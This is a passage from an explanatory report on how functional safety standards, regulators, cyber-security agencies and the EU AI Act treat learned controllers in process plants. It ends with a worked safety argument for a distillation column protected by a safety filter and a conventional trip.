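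Kurd and Kelly suggest monitors or fixed bounds to prevent hazardous outputs, which they define as outputs outside a specified set. But a valve position can be safe in one state and dangerous in another, so the permitted set must change with the state, as it does in the invented tank's filter.

Kurd and Kelly offered the criteria as a benchmark and did not report applying them to a network.

### How IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 divide a plant

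IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industries. Both separate ordinary control from safety functions. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) repeats IEC 61508's definitions. The plant is the "equipment under control", and a control system runs it. A safety function protects against a specific hazardous event by bringing the plant to a safe state or keeping it there. On a distillation column, the loop that holds the pressure belongs to the control system, and the high-pressure trip is a safety function.

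A learned controller can be treated as an ordinary control system as long as the plant doesn't claim it as a safety system. The strict development rules for safety software then don't apply, but the plant can claim very little for the controller's reliability. Under both standards, it can't claim that dangerous failures happen less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To claim a lower rate, the owner would have to develop the controller as a safety system.

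Suppose the pressure trip on a column fails once in 100 demands. At the lowest rate the plant may claim, the controller causes 0.088 demands a year, so the expected accident rate is 0.00088 a year, or one in about 1,100 years. If the company's target is one in 10,000 years, the plant needs a better trip or another layer of protection. Better evidence about the controller will not help, because the plant may not claim a lower rate for it.

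The owner also needs data or a reliability analysis to support the claimed rate, even when it is within the limit. If the evidence supports only one failure a year, the hazard study has to use that rate.

IEC 61511 also limits how much risk reduction a plant can claim for an ordinary control system that responds to a problem elsewhere. If a learned controller reduces the steam when the cooling water fails, the plant can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

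A random failure, such as a relay wearing out, happens at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure has a definite cause, and only a change to the design or procedures removes it. A learned controller's wrong moves are usually systematic, since the same measurements produce the same move every time. Installing a second copy of the network protects against a broken computer but not against wrong moves, because both copies will make the same mistake.

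### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508-3

Writers disagree about whether IEC 61508 prohibits AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes the standard as practically forbidding it, while *AI at work* (2021) states that the standard does not consider the specifics of AI systems.

An entry in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the part on software, explains some of the disagreement. It lists artificial intelligence for correcting faults as a design technique that is not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4, so a developer who uses it at those levels has to justify the choice. The entry discourages one use of AI inside safety software, but it does not prohibit a learned controller that sets the reflux and steam while a conventional trip protects the column.

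Using a network as the trip itself would be much harder to justify, mainly because the standard expects developers to start from a written specification and show at each stage that the software meets it. Training produces the network's behaviour from data or a reward, so there is no complete specification to check it against.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 offers a way to classify AI according to its role in a plant and how well existing safety methods apply to it. It contains guidance and no requirements. The identical Indian edition, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), defines the usage levels as follows:

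| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot do so, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, where the resulting function can decide automatically |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, with no automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
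| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it by segregation and control of its behaviour |

Technology is classed by the methods available for building and reviewing it. Developers can build and review class I technology entirely under existing safety standards. For class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One system can contain several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

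The learned controller on the butadiene column at Yokkaichi fits level C better than level D. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a controller that sets two valves on a column can do this by driving the column towards an interlock's limit more often. The plant's interlocks remained active and separate, which could suggest level D, but that separation only prevents the controller from disabling them.

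At level D, existing safety methods are enough whatever the technology class, and the AI may keep learning in service. At level C, the requirements also depend on the technology class, and all learning must finish before the AI enters service. Daily retraining, as in Trane's cooling plants, would not be allowed for a level C controller unless each new version was treated as a new development and went through the checks again.

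The Yokkaichi controller's class depends on the evidence its owner can provide. If tests, operating limits and monitoring together achieve the necessary risk reduction, the controller is class II; otherwise it is class III. TR 5469 does not set a numerical threshold between the two, so two assessors could reasonably disagree. If engineers can analyse and verify the trained parameters, TR 5469 allows them to treat the result as class I. The six PID parameters from the grinding-mill study could qualify, since an engineer can check them like any other tuning.

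A recent study shows how easily the choice between C and D could be reversed. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed an AI system to support operators who refuel ships with compressed hydrogen. After a leak, the system estimates the leakage rate and forecasts where the hydrogen will accumulate. If the hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves regardless of the forecast.

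Flehmig and colleagues place the system at level D because the shutdown works independently. But the forecast is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown. This would reduce demands on the shutdown function, which is the example TR 5469 gives for level C. A wrongly reassuring forecast could also delay the operators. The AI and the shutdown can use the same sensor readings, so one faulty sensor could give both of them bad data. The design does include a check on incoming data, a monitor for unusual conditions and an operator who can override the AI.

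TR 5469 also recommends ways to build a safe system around an AI component. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, list a conventional backup, a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions, and several AI components whose outputs the system compares. The Simplex architecture is a backup of this kind, and a safety filter is a supervisor. They recommend that the compared components come from different teams and use different training data and sensors. Two policies trained in the same simulator could share its errors.

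### Standards still in preparation

ISO and IEC are developing a three-part successor to TR 5469, called TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, but it has less standing than a full international standard. According to the proposal for part 2, the joint working group brings together the committees on AI and functional safety. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues described TS 22440 as still under development and knew of no standard for AI in safety-critical systems.

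A third edition of IEC 61508 has been in preparation for several years. The team that maintains the software part has an AI task force, which worked with the developers of TR 5469. Until the third edition appears, a plant owner can use TR 5469 to organise the evidence but has no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough.

### How regulators fill the gap

British authorities normally accept conformity with recognised standards as evidence that an established technology is safe. Where no suitable standard exists, an owner can argue from first principles that the technology is safe. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024) recommends such arguments for AI, because AI methods differ so much from those in the safety standards. It also warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

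A review for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) found that the regulator's safety principles are sound, but that its detailed guidance needs interpretation and additional reasoning before assessors can apply it to machine learning.

HSE is still collecting information. Its 2025 report covers about 250 uses of AI, and Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* lists the control of equipment and process plant among four main areas. The companies described their own systems in a survey, so the report shows where they use AI but not how safely it works. In an HSE presentation, Chambers (2025) proposed adapting HAZOP, fault trees and similar methods to industrial AI. The proposal is not HSE policy, but it would let assessors start from methods plants already use.

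In Norway, DNV's *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024) predicts that oil and gas companies will use AI first for documents, code and advice, and later for control. It also predicts that autonomous systems will appear first where they can do little damage. But by then the butadiene column had already been under closed-loop control for two years.

### Guidance from nine cyber-security agencies

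In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance with seven other agencies on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary, and its advice is based on the agencies' experience rather than on measured effects on plant safety.

The agencies warn that unexplained decisions make errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit. They encourage owners to look for interpretable models and ask for clear documentation of how a system reaches its decisions. However, they consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for operational technology, and the experiments on attribution support their caution.

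They recommend logging the AI's inputs, outputs and times in the audit trail, under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. If a learned controller has no internal memory, an auditor could reproduce every action from the logged measurements and a copy of the weights. Twenty measurements a minute amount to about 10.5 million numbers a year, which would fit in a small file. The log should also record which version of the weights was running and what the safety filter changed, because the command that reached the valve may differ from the controller's output.

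The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, since a problem can grow before an operator notices it. This is stricter than the practice at Yokkaichi, where no operator approves individual moves. Where AI does act directly, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest requiring a person to intervene at certain points, such as when a measurement crosses a safety threshold. The advice has a drawback, since the boiler optimisers that ran in advisory mode were abandoned.

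If the AI fails or its performance drops below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also want owners' safety procedures to cover the new ways AI can fail. They warn about the loss of manual skills, which is also a concern at Yokkaichi.

The agencies warn most strongly about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Their main reason is that such models can produce plausible but false information. The warning does not cover the small numerical networks in most learned controllers. It would apply to a language model that decided whether to shut down a column, but not necessarily to one that only proposed purity targets, as in Rosenthal's simulation, if separate systems handled safety.

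### Does the EU AI Act cover a process controller?

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has delayed these requirements until December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and until August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws.

The list includes safety components used in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not chemical production in general. Under the Act, anything that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, counts as a safety component. An AI system that trips a power station's boiler would therefore probably be high-risk. The owner of a controller that only saves fuel has a good case that it falls outside the rules, but would have to show that its failure endangers nobody. That is harder to argue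 if a hazard study counts the controller's failures as demands on the trip.

The rules for products could apply to an AI safety component of, for example, pressure equipment, if EU law requires an independent body to assess that equipment. A learned controller that a chemical company adds to an existing column with a conventional trip and relief valve will usually not meet this description.

The butadiene controller would therefore probably not count as high-risk if it ran in the EU, but the operator of a similar controller at a gas or power plant would need legal advice. A plant exempt from the high-risk duties would still have to follow other industrial safety laws.

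### A safety argument for one column

In this invented example, a learned controller with fixed weights sets the reflux and steam for a column. A safety filter limits the controller's moves, and a separate trip shuts off the steam at high pressure. The trip fails once in 100 demands. The company wants no more than one overpressure accident in 1,000 years, so there may be at most one demand on the trip in ten years from all causes together. There have been no demands in four years of learned control.

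| Claim | Evidence | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The controller keeps the pressure within its limit in normal operation and in known upsets | Simulations in two independent models, checked against plant records | Covers only the simulated conditions |
| The loss of any one input does not make the controller dangerous | Perturbation tests, and simulations with each input disconnected or stuck | Does not cover several faults at once |
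| The trip acts in time in the worst known scenarios | A falsification search, replayed with the trip's measured response time | The search may have missed a worse scenario |
| The filter blocks moves that would take the pressure over its limit | A mathematical proof | Assumes correct sensors and disturbances within the stated range |
| The trip works in 99 of 100 demands and shares no sensor or valve with the controller | Test records, reliability data and plant drawings | Depends on regular testing |
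| The trip faces no more than one demand in ten years | Four years without a demand | Not enough to support the claim |

The last claim is still unsupported. By the earlier calculation for clean records, four years without a demand show only that the demand rate is below 0.75 a year, at 95% confidence. If the trip fails once in 100 demands, that limit puts the accident rate below 0.0075 a year, or one accident in about 130 years. The company would need about 30 years without a demand to support its target this way.

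Simulated operation cannot easily replace the missing plant record. The company could simulate 30 years in a few days, but the resulting rate would depend on how often it assumed pumps fail, valves stick and feeds change. An assessor would ask for evidence of those frequencies and of how accurately the simulator represents rare upsets.

Improving the trip is more practical. If it failed only once in 750 demands, the column would meet the target even at 0.75 demands a year. That failure probability is within SIL 2, and engineers know how to design and test a trip to that level. The safety argument would then rely less on the opaque controller and more on equipment that engineers can inspect.

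Suppose the company kept the old trip, and cooling water failures already caused one demand on it every 20 years. The controller could then cause at most one more every 20 years. Even a perfect operating record would not support a claim that the controller meets this limit, because the rate is lower than the standards allow a company to claim for an ordinary control system.

If the company retrains the controller, it has to repeat the simulations, input tests and falsification search, and the four-year record no longer describes the controller in use. The filter's proof and the trip's test records remain valid as long as the column and its disturbances stay within the assumed range.
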